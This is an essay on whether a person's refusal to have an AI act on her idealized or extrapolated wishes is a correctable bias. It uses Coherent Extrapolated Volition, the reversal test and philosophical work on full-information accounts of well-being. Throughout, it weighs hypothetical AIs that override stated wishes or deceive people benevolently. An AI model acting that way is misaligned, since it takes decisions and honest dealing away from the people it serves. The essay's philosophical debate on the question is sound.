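# Whether refusing to be idealized is a bias that an idealized self would correct

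## What it means to refuse idealization

A person refuses idealization when they want others not to consult their idealized self, not to act on what that self would want, or not to turn them into it. An idealized self is a hypothetical version of a person with better information, better reasoning or a better character. Philosophers used such selves mostly to explain what makes something good for someone, long before anyone thought of building machines around them. According to LessWrong, a discussion site for reasoning and AI, the closest academic precursors of the idea include the "ideal advisor" theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, on which your good is roughly what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you.

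Idealization became a practical matter once people started to ask what a very powerful AI should do on our behalf. Some proposals would have it serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought better, instead of the wishes they voice. Many people don't want to live under such an arrangement. Their reluctance might be a mistake that more knowledge and clearer thinking would correct, or it might be reasonable.

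### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which starts from a simple example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but you know it is in box B.

Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond, which is actually in box B. Giving him box A doesn't feel like helping, and Yudkowsky gives four ways of explaining why. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will later wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the diamond all along, and "box A" was only his guess at where it was. And he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Some of these explanations can hold without the others. A drug could make Fred delighted with an empty box, which would prevent the disappointment and regret, but he would still lack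 the diamond.

Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he chooses box A. Fred's extrapolated volition is what he would want after changes of this sort, in this case learning a single fact. You can know this and still not know what to do. You might advise Fred to ask for B, or open both boxes and let him look. You might hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Most of these get Fred his diamond, but they treat him very differently, and someone who objects to one may accept another. The secret switch is the most awkward because it involves deceiving him. *Position* (2026) defends an idealized target for AI but adds minimum requirements of honesty and predictable rules that even extrapolated wishes may not override, because an idealized humanity might endorse some benevolent deception.

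Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a reference site for AI alignment, uses more everyday examples. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. Or there is orange juice but it is poisonous, so you don't bring it, because your friend doesn't want to die. In both cases the standard is what the friend wants. In the article's example of unhelpfulness, you bring a vegetarian a pepperoni pizza because pepperoni would taste best to them.

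The argument is stronger for a superintelligent AI than for a friend who might fetch the wrong box, because an AI that carried out everyone's requests to the letter could do far more harm. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes the worry that people as they are now are probably confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive, so it would be a mistake to make their current wishes the target. Yudkowsky's answer was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that such an AI act on the extrapolated wishes of humankind where those wishes agree. On Arbital's account, the AI would leave people alone where their wishes disagree, such as about pizza toppings, and CEV is far too difficult a goal for anybody's first advanced AI. People still argue about the proposal, and GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page lists posts as recent as April 2026.

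The same choice comes up with much weaker systems. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from political representation, where a delegate does what you say and a trustee acts in your interest, even if that sometimes means going against your short-term preferences. In machine learning, a delegate is a system trained to imitate a person's past choices, and a trustee is one trained to maximize a learned measure of the person's welfare. Someone who refuses idealization is roughly asking for a delegate.

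### Four changes, and how far they reach

Yudkowsky's formula describes our wish under four changes. The first, "knew more", applies to Fred's choice between the boxes. Suppose Fred asks for box A, won't consider that the diamond might be in B, won't discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant on finding A empty. Yudkowsky calls his volition "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself. From the outside, a refusal to be idealized can look just like this. But Fred is muddled because he would be indignant, not because he won't consider being wrong. If he said "give me A, and if it's empty, that's my problem", he might be unwise, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself.

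"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, you might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought you would find, and prefer, a simple way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" is much more ambitious. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but we look inside his mind and find that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If we turn down the hatred in our model of Fred, the modelled Fred is horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The ideal that condemns the plan is Fred's own, which is supposed to distinguish this from improving Fred to somebody else's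 taste.

The last change is "had grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so a model in which Fred matured alone in a padded cell would misrepresent him. Yudkowsky means all of humankind here, but for one person with close ties to a small place, it would presumably matter a good deal who the others were.

When Arbital states the idea for a single individual, it omits growing up together and keeps three changes: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with somewhat better self-control. The third raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Any such list of changes is an idealization procedure. Different lists can produce different idealized selves from the same person, so anyone who speaks of *the* idealized self has already picked a list.

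Extrapolations also differ in how far they go from the person's actual decision, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero". He measures the distance by how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance the person would readily agree once somebody explained, as Fred would about the boxes. At medium distance the wish would seem obvious in hindsight, but only after long education and argument, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve. At long distance the present person would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible" rather than outrageous. Another Fred in the essay is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of teaching before he could say how a friendly AI should work, and his present self might not recognize the man he had become by then.

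Yudkowsky would have friends act only on short-distance extrapolations of each other's wishes. He allowed an AI to extrapolate further, but suggested that distance should weaken a positive instruction much faster than a warning, so that our remote future selves could easily stop us from doing something but could hardly ever push us into it. Later in the same essay he made this rule optional. Refusing idealization makes little difference at short distance, because an explanation is enough to change the person's mind. It starts to matter when the explanation would take years or could not succeed.

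### What Ruth might be refusing

Ruth lives in the fishing village where she was born. An AI could arrange her money, house and work according to what she would want if she were fully informed and clear-headed. She asks it not to. Nobody has told her what that version of her would choose.

Ruth's case is simpler than Yudkowsky's proposal because it involves only her and a better-informed version of her. His proposal covers humankind as a whole. He hoped it would produce a small set of background rules without managing anyone's life in detail, and he included a way to end it if our extrapolated selves reject it. He also argued against starting from individual volitions, because a collective arrangement can later hand over to individuals, but an individual one can't redesign the whole.

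Ruth's request could mean at least three things. One is that she doesn't want anyone to model her. To work out what a better-informed Ruth would want, the AI needs a good model of the actual one, and Yudkowsky considered anything from an approximate model of the mind to a complete readout of the brain. She may not want anyone to know that much about her. He also took seriously the worry that a sufficiently detailed model might itself be a person, which would give Ruth a reason to object that has little to do with her own interests. And he allowed that extrapolation might find that people wouldn't want a mere machine to predict them at all.

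Some evidence suggests that people care how a machine learns about them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. The participants viewed systems that ask for their preferences more favorably than systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. The study was about personalized chatbots, and preferring one method doesn't mean refusing the other. Still, Ruth wouldn't be unusual if she were happy to tell the AI things but unhappy to have it infer them.

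Or she may not mind the model, and may even read its verdict with interest, but object only to the AI acting on that verdict against what she has told it. In medicine, by contrast, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend using a language model trained on one patient's own data, a "digital psychological twin", to predict which treatment the patient would choose after losing the capacity to decide. They report that a prototype of a similar tool was up to 70.6% accurate, which matches or beats typical estimates for human surrogates. They want people to give permission in advance wherever possible, and they would respect a person's objection to the use of, say, their social media posts.

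But such a patient can't speak, whereas Ruth has already given an answer, which the AI's verdict would replace. The medical twin also aims to model the patient's values as they actually were, without idealizing them. Even then, an accurate prediction may not be enough. The group's original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, contrasts the view that respecting someone's autonomy just means choosing what they would choose with the view that how the choice is made also matters. On the stricter view, a prediction must at least rest on information that the person would not reject as inappropriate. Ruth has a stronger claim to that view than the patient does, because one can simply ask her.

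The remaining possibility is that Ruth doesn't want to become the idealized Ruth. Yudkowsky's procedure doesn't require her to. It only estimates what would happen if a mind were given new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for fifty more years. In practice, though, if the better-informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to be more like her, an AI that acts on those wishes will try to change the actual Ruth.

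Objections to this kind of change don't depend on AI. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues for a moral right to refuse transformative experiences, which alter a person's core values in ways the person may be unable to predict. One of his examples is Samuel, a seventeen-year-old with the credits to enter university a year early. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by making him go, even if going were the smarter decision and would make him happier in the end.

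Ruth might hold any one of these objections without the others. She could very much want to become better informed by reading and asking around, and still not want an AI to act on her conclusions before she has reached them.

### Why she might refuse

Her reasons matter as much as what she is refusing. She may not know what idealization involves. If she thinks the AI would alter her brain, when it would only build a model, a short explanation might resolve her objection or leave her with a different one.

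She may also know perfectly well and be afraid. Fear can be a response to a real danger or to nothing much, and she can't tell which from the feeling alone.

Or she may distrust whoever does the idealizing, whether the company that runs the AI or the AI itself. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of this kind of trust, in which participants gave human workers a mean score of 3.41, teams of humans and AI 3.43, and AI agents alone 3.02. About 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI and 62% had a positive attitude to it, so unfamiliarity or hostility can't fully explain the gap. The difference is modest, and participants were judging scenarios.

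Ruth might also doubt that a machine can get *her* right, even if it does well for people in general. The results so far are mixed. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, the simulations recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots but matched people's individual judgements far less well than people matched their own. But Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model that drew on interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, close to how reliably people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Both tests compare a model's predictions with the person as they are, so they can't check a prediction about an idealized Ruth, who doesn't exist.

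Finally, she may refuse because she is attached to herself as she is, or to her life in the village. Unlike the other grounds, this one does not require her to be missing a fact, expecting harm, or suspecting anyone.

The four changes in the formula affect some of these grounds much more than others. Knowing more removes ignorance of the procedure by definition. It would also show the idealized Ruth whether her distrust is deserved, though the actual Ruth would still have to take somebody's word for the result. Longer thought might overcome her fear, and so might her own wish to be braver, if she has one. Attachment seems the hardest to remove, because on Yudkowsky's terms the obvious way to correct it as a fault is for Ruth herself to wish she were less attached. Most real refusals probably mix several of these grounds, and Ruth may not be able to say how much each contributes.

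Some people would say that when a person asks an AI not to idealize her, her refusal is a bias caused by fear, ignorance or a fondness for things as they are, and that idealization would correct it. Others would say that her refusal can be perfectly reasonable and need not rest on a mistake that better information would correct. Still others would say that her idealized self can't settle the matter, because letting that self judge the refusal is already doing what she asked the AI not to do.

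## The case that refusal is a bias idealization would correct

Ruth has asked the AI not to act on what a better-informed Ruth would want. Someone who thinks she is making a mistake could argue as follows.

1. Ruth refuses because of status quo bias, fear or ignorance. (Status quo bias is an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.)
2. Ruth herself regards these as faults. If she noticed that one of them lay behind a decision of hers, she would want to think again.
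3. Idealization removes all three.
4. So the idealized Ruth would not refuse.
5. A wish that would disappear along with its owner's faults deserves less weight than one that would remain, so the actual Ruth's refusal deserves less weight than she gives it.

The critic claims only that Ruth would rather not turn something down out of a fear she can't justify. This doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of how she should live, such as that courage is admirable or that villages are backward. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about the Fred who wanted to murder Steve. The conclusion is also fairly modest, since Ruth's refusal could deserve less weight than she thinks and still deserve enough that the AI should do as she asks.

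### Which change removes which fault

"Knew more" removes ignorance, and "thought faster" should remove status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) treats that bias as a reasoning error in which someone wrongly judges an option better because it is the status quo, and enough careful thought ought to expose such an error.

If Ruth is still afraid once she knows the facts, "were more the people we wished we were" could remove her fear only if she wishes she were braver. The role of "had grown up farther together" is the least obvious. It might remove suspicions that Ruth picked up from her neighbours, and that the whole village would have dropped after years of learning about such machines alongside everyone else.

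The critic's opening claim, that these faults are what moves Ruth, is empirical. People do favour existing arrangements in ordinary choices. In *Status quo bias impedes active travel policy* (2023), for example, people rated an identical town layout lower when it was only planned than when it was already in place. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the example of coffee, which some countries once banned as an unacceptable drug. This makes it reasonable to suspect Ruth of the same bias, but it can't show that she has it.

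Bostrom and Ord also exempt fondness for what one already has, which can look very like the bias. Most students given a mug decline to swap it for chocolate, and most students given chocolate decline to swap it for a mug. The students may have grown fond of what they had, and Bostrom and Ord allow that this need not be irrational. They set such fondness aside because they are interested in ethical judgements, where the task is to judge soundly and not just to report one's likings. Ruth, however, is deciding about her own life, where her likings matter a great deal. If she refuses because she is fond of her life as it is, there may be no error for better thinking to correct.

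There is also a problem with the claim that idealization removes the faults and leaves a clear answer. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an attempt by economists to do something similar on a small scale. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave contradictory answers to survey questions about hypothetical health risks. The proposal is to estimate from those answers how much the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, replace both distortions with the values that a standard theory of rational choice prescribes, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment.

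This works only if the patient has a consistent set of preferences underneath the errors, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that nobody has shown that people do. Sound reasoning may be unable to rank some pairs of options, so a choice that varies with how the options are presented isn't necessarily a correctable mistake. Suppose Ruth says no when the AI offers to "take over" her affairs and yes when it offers to "look after" them. Her inconsistency doesn't show which answer reflects her real preference. An idealized Ruth might have no preference, in which case the actual Ruth's liking for the status quo would have broken a tie rather than overruled a better judgement.

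### Why this is a debunking explanation

Even if all the critic's claims about Ruth's motives are true, they don't prove that she should accept. They provide a debunking explanation, which gives a reason to stop trusting a judgement by describing what causes it, but doesn't show that the judgement is false.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of a debunking argument. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person believes something. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't follow the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. For example, a belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified even if it happens to be true, and someone who learns where it came from should stop relying on it.

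The causal premise holds only if the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The disease doesn't discredit those views if it only drew Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or if it prompted him to look for good reasons that then sustained his belief. So the critic needs to show more than that Ruth was frightened when she first heard of the offer, because she may have had a good reason as well, or found one since.

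Kahane thinks debunking works best where people have only their intuitions to go on. If Ruth says that the company running the AI has lied before, she has given a reason, and the critic has to deal with it. She is much more vulnerable to debunking if she says only that the idea feels wrong, at least if she means that accepting would be bad for her. But if she means just that she doesn't want it, she hasn't made a claim that could be unjustified in Kahane's sense.

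Debunking can also discredit both sides of a dispute. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that unwarranted optimism about technology may be as strong as status quo bias, and proposes a test for it. If Ruth's neighbour accepts idealization because it is new and impressive, his acceptance is no better founded than her refusal. Debunking both leaves open whether to accept idealization.

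Yudkowsky has said things that support both sides. Asked what happens if someone disagrees with the result of CEV, he called arguing with your own extrapolated volition silly and even harmful, because you would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer". That is more or less the critic's view of Ruth. But in the same reply he denied that CEV has any moral authority and said he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He also thought that, among friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", partly because people are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He added that different precautions apply to an AI. He didn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it when he insisted.

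### Horror at a better future

Yudkowsky also had an argument about fear. When considering whether the programmers of such an AI should look at the outcome before committing to it, he asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. If you showed America in 2000 to people from 1800, some abolitionists would be glad to find slavery gone. Others would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that Black people were people, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky concluded that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because things will have got better.

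In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) he made the same point about Benjamin Franklin, who would be amazed, disgusted and frightened by the 21st century, though he would probably agree that life had improved. Visions of the future seem to have the same effect on us. *visualizing utopia* contrasts a conservative utopia, which is today's world with a few specific improvements, with a radical one that doesn't aim to resemble today's world at all. The radical one sounds more perfect but also scarier.

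The reasoning is easier to assess as a matter of probability. If you show someone a future and they recoil, the odds that the future is worse than the present change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(horror if worse) ÷ P(horror if better)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a future is equally likely to be better or worse, and that 95% of people would be horrified by a worse future and 90% by a better one. Horror then raises the odds that the future is worse only from 1 to about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence. If only 30% would be horrified by a better future, the odds rise to more than 3 to 1, and the horror is a serious warning. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often good futures horrify people. One can accept that *something* in a good future would shock nearly everyone and still think that people would rarely reject such a future as a whole. In Yudkowsky's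 own account, Franklin is shocked but still approves.

He thought horror proves little, but he didn't treat it as a good sign. In the 2009 essay, he called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs, and pointed out that the vast majority of possible changes are for the worse. In 2004, he thought that a "Last Judge", someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might have to inspect the outcome and approve or reject it before the programmers went ahead.

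Some readers dispute the history. One commenter on *utopian hope versus reality* thinks a man from the past would dislike our world because his values are practically extinct in it, and compares him to us looking at a future full of warm, healthy, space-travelling machines that care only about paperclips. The commenter also doubts that the man's values would have converged with ours if he had understood the natural world better. Another commenter, in the 2013 rerun of *Eutopia is Scary*, imagines taking a freezing European peasant from the year 1000 back to ancient Rome with its public baths. He would be better off, but the worship of many gods would probably horrify him, so people can recoil from better conditions in the past as well as the future.

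The first objection is more serious. We call the year 2000 an improvement on 1800, but the changes in between shaped the values we judge by. If someone from 1800 who was horrified by 2000 would have changed their mind after learning more and thinking harder, as many defenders of slavery perhaps would have, their horror came from a fault. If they wouldn't have, it came from a real difference in values and is accurate evidence of that difference. We can't assume that most of the horror came from a fault.

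The argument has limited bearing on Ruth, because she is refusing a way of making decisions before she knows what decisions it would lead to. If the AI showed her the life that the idealized Ruth had chosen and she recoiled from it, the argument would give her a good reason to look again before trusting her first reaction.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias is harder to detect than ignorance because a person can know all the facts and still have it. Bostrom and Ord designed their reversal test for this problem and apply it to the debate about making people more intelligent. Many people think that raising intelligence, even by a medically safe method, would have bad consequences overall, for instance because people would get bored more quickly or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to *lower* intelligence by a safe method, and hardly anyone thinks it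 would.

Anyone who rejects both changes is committed to thinking that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum, which means that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Local optima are rare. If G(λ) is how good the consequences are at intelligence level λ, and the curve is smooth, a peak can occur only where the slope G′(λ) is zero. The curve may have several peaks, but at most points the slope isn't zero, so either a slightly higher or a slightly lower λ is better.

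So it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly at a peak, unless something put it there. Kahane and Savulescu (2015), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that evolution and the genetic lottery are "morally blind" and are unlikely to have produced the best level by our own values, utilitarian or not. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on people who reject change in both directions. If they can't explain why the present level is best, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, though not proof of it.

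The test doesn't favour every change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of present heights. But they think the US President's Council on Bioethics owed its readers an explanation for worrying about much longer lives while saying that it didn't want shorter ones and denying that the present lifespan was ideal.

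Suppose Ruth says that her life would go worse if decisions about it rested on more information and better reasoning. Presumably she wouldn't want them to rest on less information and poorer reasoning either, so she has to explain why the present amount is best. What she knows about money, for example, probably depends on which teachers she had and what her neighbours happened to mention. If she can't explain it, the critic has good reason to suspect her of bias.

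Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of answer, which they think fail for intelligence but can succeed elsewhere. The first is that evolution has already produced the best level. This is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size, but much less so for a trait whose uses have changed, such as our liking for sugar, which helped when food was scarce and harms us now that it isn't. This answer gives Ruth little help, because evolution did not determine how much she knows about pensions.

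Transition costs are a better answer. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement, even if the metric system is superior, because switching would cost so much. If Ruth sold her house and moved to a city, as her idealized self would want, she would lose friends and habits that took decades to form. Bostrom and Ord reply that such losses happen once, while the benefits are permanent. This reply is strong for a society that will last for centuries, but weaker for a woman of sixty, who has fewer years in which to benefit.

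She might also argue that although the present amount may not be the best, a change could go badly wrong. Bostrom and Ord answer that the results may also be much better than anyone expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of ours, debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could never have foreseen literature, music or science. But the example relies on beings who already have modern intelligence to judge how well things turned out. For Ruth, much of the risk is that the AI will get her wrong, and she may have no way to notice if it does.

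The last answer is that the change would turn her into someone else, which might be bad for the Ruth who exists now. Bostrom and Ord take this concern seriously for very large enhancements, but point out that children also change profoundly as they grow up and nobody thinks that is bad for them. If the AI only models a better-informed Ruth, the actual Ruth doesn't change, so this answer doesn't apply directly. But she can still complain that she would have to live in arrangements made to suit a different woman.

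Bostrom and Ord add in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large. On a hillside, a small step uphill takes you higher, but a long jump may carry you over the peak and down the other side. Many idealizations are long jumps. For Ruth, another week's thought about her savings is a small step, but fifty years of further growth might produce wishes so distant, in Yudkowsky's sense, that she couldn't understand them. So the test gives good grounds for suspicion if she refuses even a little more information, but much weaker grounds if she refuses to let a remote version of herself run her life.

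### The poisoned water

Bostrom and Ord have a second version that takes account of transition costs, risk and the rest in one judgement. In it, a poison that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will slowly become more intelligent than they ever were. It would be absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would therefore also have been good to take the therapy if there had never been any poison, because the consequences are the same.

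The case works because "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and these usually coincide. People favour the therapy when it preserves the present level, and later favour leaving things alone even though the level will rise. Once the two meanings differ, it is hard to keep believing that the original level was best.

This general scheme is called the double reversal test. You suppose that something threatens to move a parameter one way, ask whether it would be good to counteract it, and then ask whether it would be good to undo the countermeasure once the threat passes. If undoing it wouldn't be good, there is a strong but not conclusive case for making the same change without any threat.

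Suppose an illness is about to cloud Ruth's memory and reasoning, and a permanent treatment will sharpen them just enough to compensate. She takes it. Years later the illness fades, leaving her sharper than she has ever been. She surely wouldn't want to damage her brain to return to her old level. So being sharper seems good for her whether or not she gets ill, and a refusal that rests on denying this looks biased.

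Bostrom and Ord also suggest a way to extend their argument to large changes. They imagine a series of poisonings, each followed by a therapy and then a recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's, and ask at which point people should have stopped. If Ruth can't name one either, she has some reason to accept the whole series of small improvements. But that is a reason to welcome becoming sharper herself, one step at a time, using her own judgement throughout. It doesn't cover an AI that goes straight to the end of the series and acts on what it finds there.

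### Whether the tests reach who decides

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize. He also thinks their account of the burden of proof needs clarifying, and that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden in a way Bostrom and Ord missed. Clarke is writing about intelligence, but the test's range matters especially in Ruth's case, because her refusal may have nothing to do with how much information is best.

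If she wants to become better informed by her own efforts, she doesn't reject change in both directions, so the test gives no reason to suspect bias. She objects to the AI deciding for her, however well it would decide.

Bostrom and Ord's method also covers only the consequences of a change. They leave open the possibility that some acts are wrong even when the results are good, and they admit that their tests can't fully deal with objections of that kind. If Ruth thinks the AI would choose well but that the choice belongs to her, she isn't predicting a bad outcome, so there is no prediction to test. Real people often mix the two kinds of objection. Bostrom and Ord note that with some critics of enhancement, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, it is hard to tell whether they object to the effects or to the exercise of control itself. If Ruth adds that letting the AI decide would make her life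 worse, that part of her objection can be tested.

Bostrom and Ord do try to treat control itself as a parameter. Some people object that genetic engineering would give parents too much influence over what their children are like, so Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be better if parents had less influence than they have now. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to think it would, and they allow that his view may pass the test. In Ruth's case, the parameter would be how much say she has over her own life, which the AI would reduce. Quite possibly she would like more say than she has now, over her doctors, her landlord or the fishing quota, and if so, she passes the test as Sandel does.

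The critic can choose a different parameter, such as how far Ruth relies on other people's judgement. She already takes advice from a doctor and a bank. If she wouldn't want to rely on them less, why is the present amount exactly right? This is a fair question, and it might be hard to answer for someone who refuses to hear the AI's opinion at all. But Ruth can turn down her doctor's advice, and she is refusing an arrangement in which she couldn't turn down the AI's. Losing the power to say no isn't obviously a small increase in the reliance she already accepts, and the reasoning about peaks and slopes needs a quantity that varies by small steps.

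The double reversal test supports Ruth even more clearly. Suppose the illness makes her unable to manage her affairs, and the AI steps in and makes the decisions she would have made if she were well. That seems a good way to preserve things as they were. Almost everyone would say the AI should hand the decisions back when she recovers, even if it had managed her money rather better than she used to. The poisoned-water case supports enhancement because undoing the countermeasure there would be absurd. Here undoing it seems right, so the test gives no reason to let the AI take over while Ruth is well. The critic could reply that wanting one's decisions back is itself status quo bias, but would then need some other evidence for this.

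## The case that refusal can be sound as it stands

The critic expects Ruth to stop refusing once idealization has removed her ignorance, her fear and her status quo bias. There are at least four ways to defend her, any of which could succeed if the others failed. She may be right to prefer what she already has. The idealized Ruth may be too unlike her to speak for her. She may have good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know what she really wants. Or she may refuse because she can't tell whether the AI has understood her correctly.

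### Preferring what already exists

In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its drink with New Coke, a sweeter version that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected because they didn't want to lose the old drink, and the company later brought it back. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Jacob Nebel (2015) starts from this episode and asks whether such preferences are irrational. He uses "status quo bias" more neutrally than Bostrom and Ord do, to mean a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the tendency is a mistake.

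Nebel's answer depends on where reasons come from. On a subjective theory, you have reason to want something only if wanting it would help you get something else you want. On an objective theory, features of the thing itself can give you a reason to want it. Subjective theories are important in economics, where many people also regard status quo bias as irrational. Nebel thinks they can't plausibly hold both a subjective theory and the view that status quo bias is irrational.

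A subjectivist might say that status quo bias is irrational because you would lose it if you were fully informed and thought clearly, which is what the critic says about Ruth. Nebel replies that information often isn't the issue, since economists have found the bias even where people seem to know as much about one option as the other. The subjectivist could instead stipulate that idealization removes status quo bias. Idealized people would then lack it by definition, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Similarly, stipulating that someone's idealized self doesn't drink coffee wouldn't explain why her wish for coffee is irrational.

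Or the subjectivist might say that the bias is arbitrary. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except a future Tuesday, so he would choose several hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day. That preference seems irrational, perhaps because it is arbitrary to treat Tuesdays differently. Nebel doubts that preferring what exists now is arbitrary in the same way. What "now" refers to depends on when you are speaking, just as what "I" refers to depends on who is speaking, and nobody thinks it irrational to prefer something because it is better for *me*. He thinks the Tuesday preference is arbitrary because nothing about Tuesdays gives a reason for it, and subjectivists have given up reasons of that kind.

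The critic can accept all this and keep part of the case, because the original claim was that Ruth *herself* regards status quo bias as a fault. If she wishes she were less attached to things as they are, her own wish justifies removing the attachment in idealization, and nobody has to stipulate that it should go. Nebel's argument still supports her refusal if she has noticed her attachment and doesn't mind it.

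He also thinks an objective theory can support the bias in some cases. The theory comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued in "Rescuing Conservatism" that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Nebel illustrates this with the Book of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. Job still has every reason to wish that none of it had happened. Similarly, people who would happily exchange the *Mona Lisa* for a slightly better painting care about how much value there is in the world rather than about the *Mona Lisa* itself.

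If Cohen is right, Ruth can answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage a way of life worth keeping. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for a change may be stronger than the reason to preserve. He also points out that the principle covers only valuable things. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about the "dominated housewife" who adapts to her situation until her preferences are distorted. Cohen's principle doesn't support a preference for being dominated, and it wouldn't support Ruth if she clung to the village because a harsh life had taught her to expect nothing better.

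The obvious objection, which Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspected was right, is that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. Nebel agrees that the principle and the bias go together, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He gives no new argument for the principle, so the case for it depends largely on how far one trusts cases like Job's. Those cases are most convincing when the thing lost is a person. Ruth's house is less clearly like one of Job's children, and her savings account certainly isn't. Nebel also warns that people who accept the principle may use it to rationalize keeping things as they are more often than they should.

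The idealized Ruth could accept Cohen's principle too. If the actual Ruth has good reason to keep her house and her neighbours, a competent model of a better-informed Ruth should reflect that reason and favour keeping them. So the principle gives stronger support to keeping the things Ruth loves than to her refusal. It supports the refusal only if she wants to preserve the practice of running her own life. Nebel counts practices among the valuable things that Cohen's principle covers, and deciding for oneself over a lifetime seems to qualify. An AI that arranged Ruth's affairs would end that practice, even if it arranged them well.

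### Whether the idealized Ruth can speak for her

Philosophers who explain a person's good by what an idealized self would want have faced a similar objection. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes Peter Railton's version, on which something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed self is an adviser, so this version doesn't assign Ruth the tastes of someone who knows everything. A Ruth who knew everything would have no use for a weather forecast, but she would want the actual Ruth to want one before going out in a boat.

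The philosopher David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, on LessWrong, summarizes his argument. Some facts about a life may be available only to someone who lives it, so the idealized self would have to live all the lives she is comparing. She could live them one after another and remember each. But one of the lives open to Ruth is that of a woman who has never lived outside the village, and somebody who arrives there with memories of three cities can't find out what that life is like. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then know what every life is like, but the verdicts she reached while living them might contradict each other, and she would need some way to decide which one counts.

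Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarizes in a review. The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her adviser may care about different things. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this hurts them, her adviser must feel for them. If the woman herself has no such feeling, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying intuition that the standards by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends.

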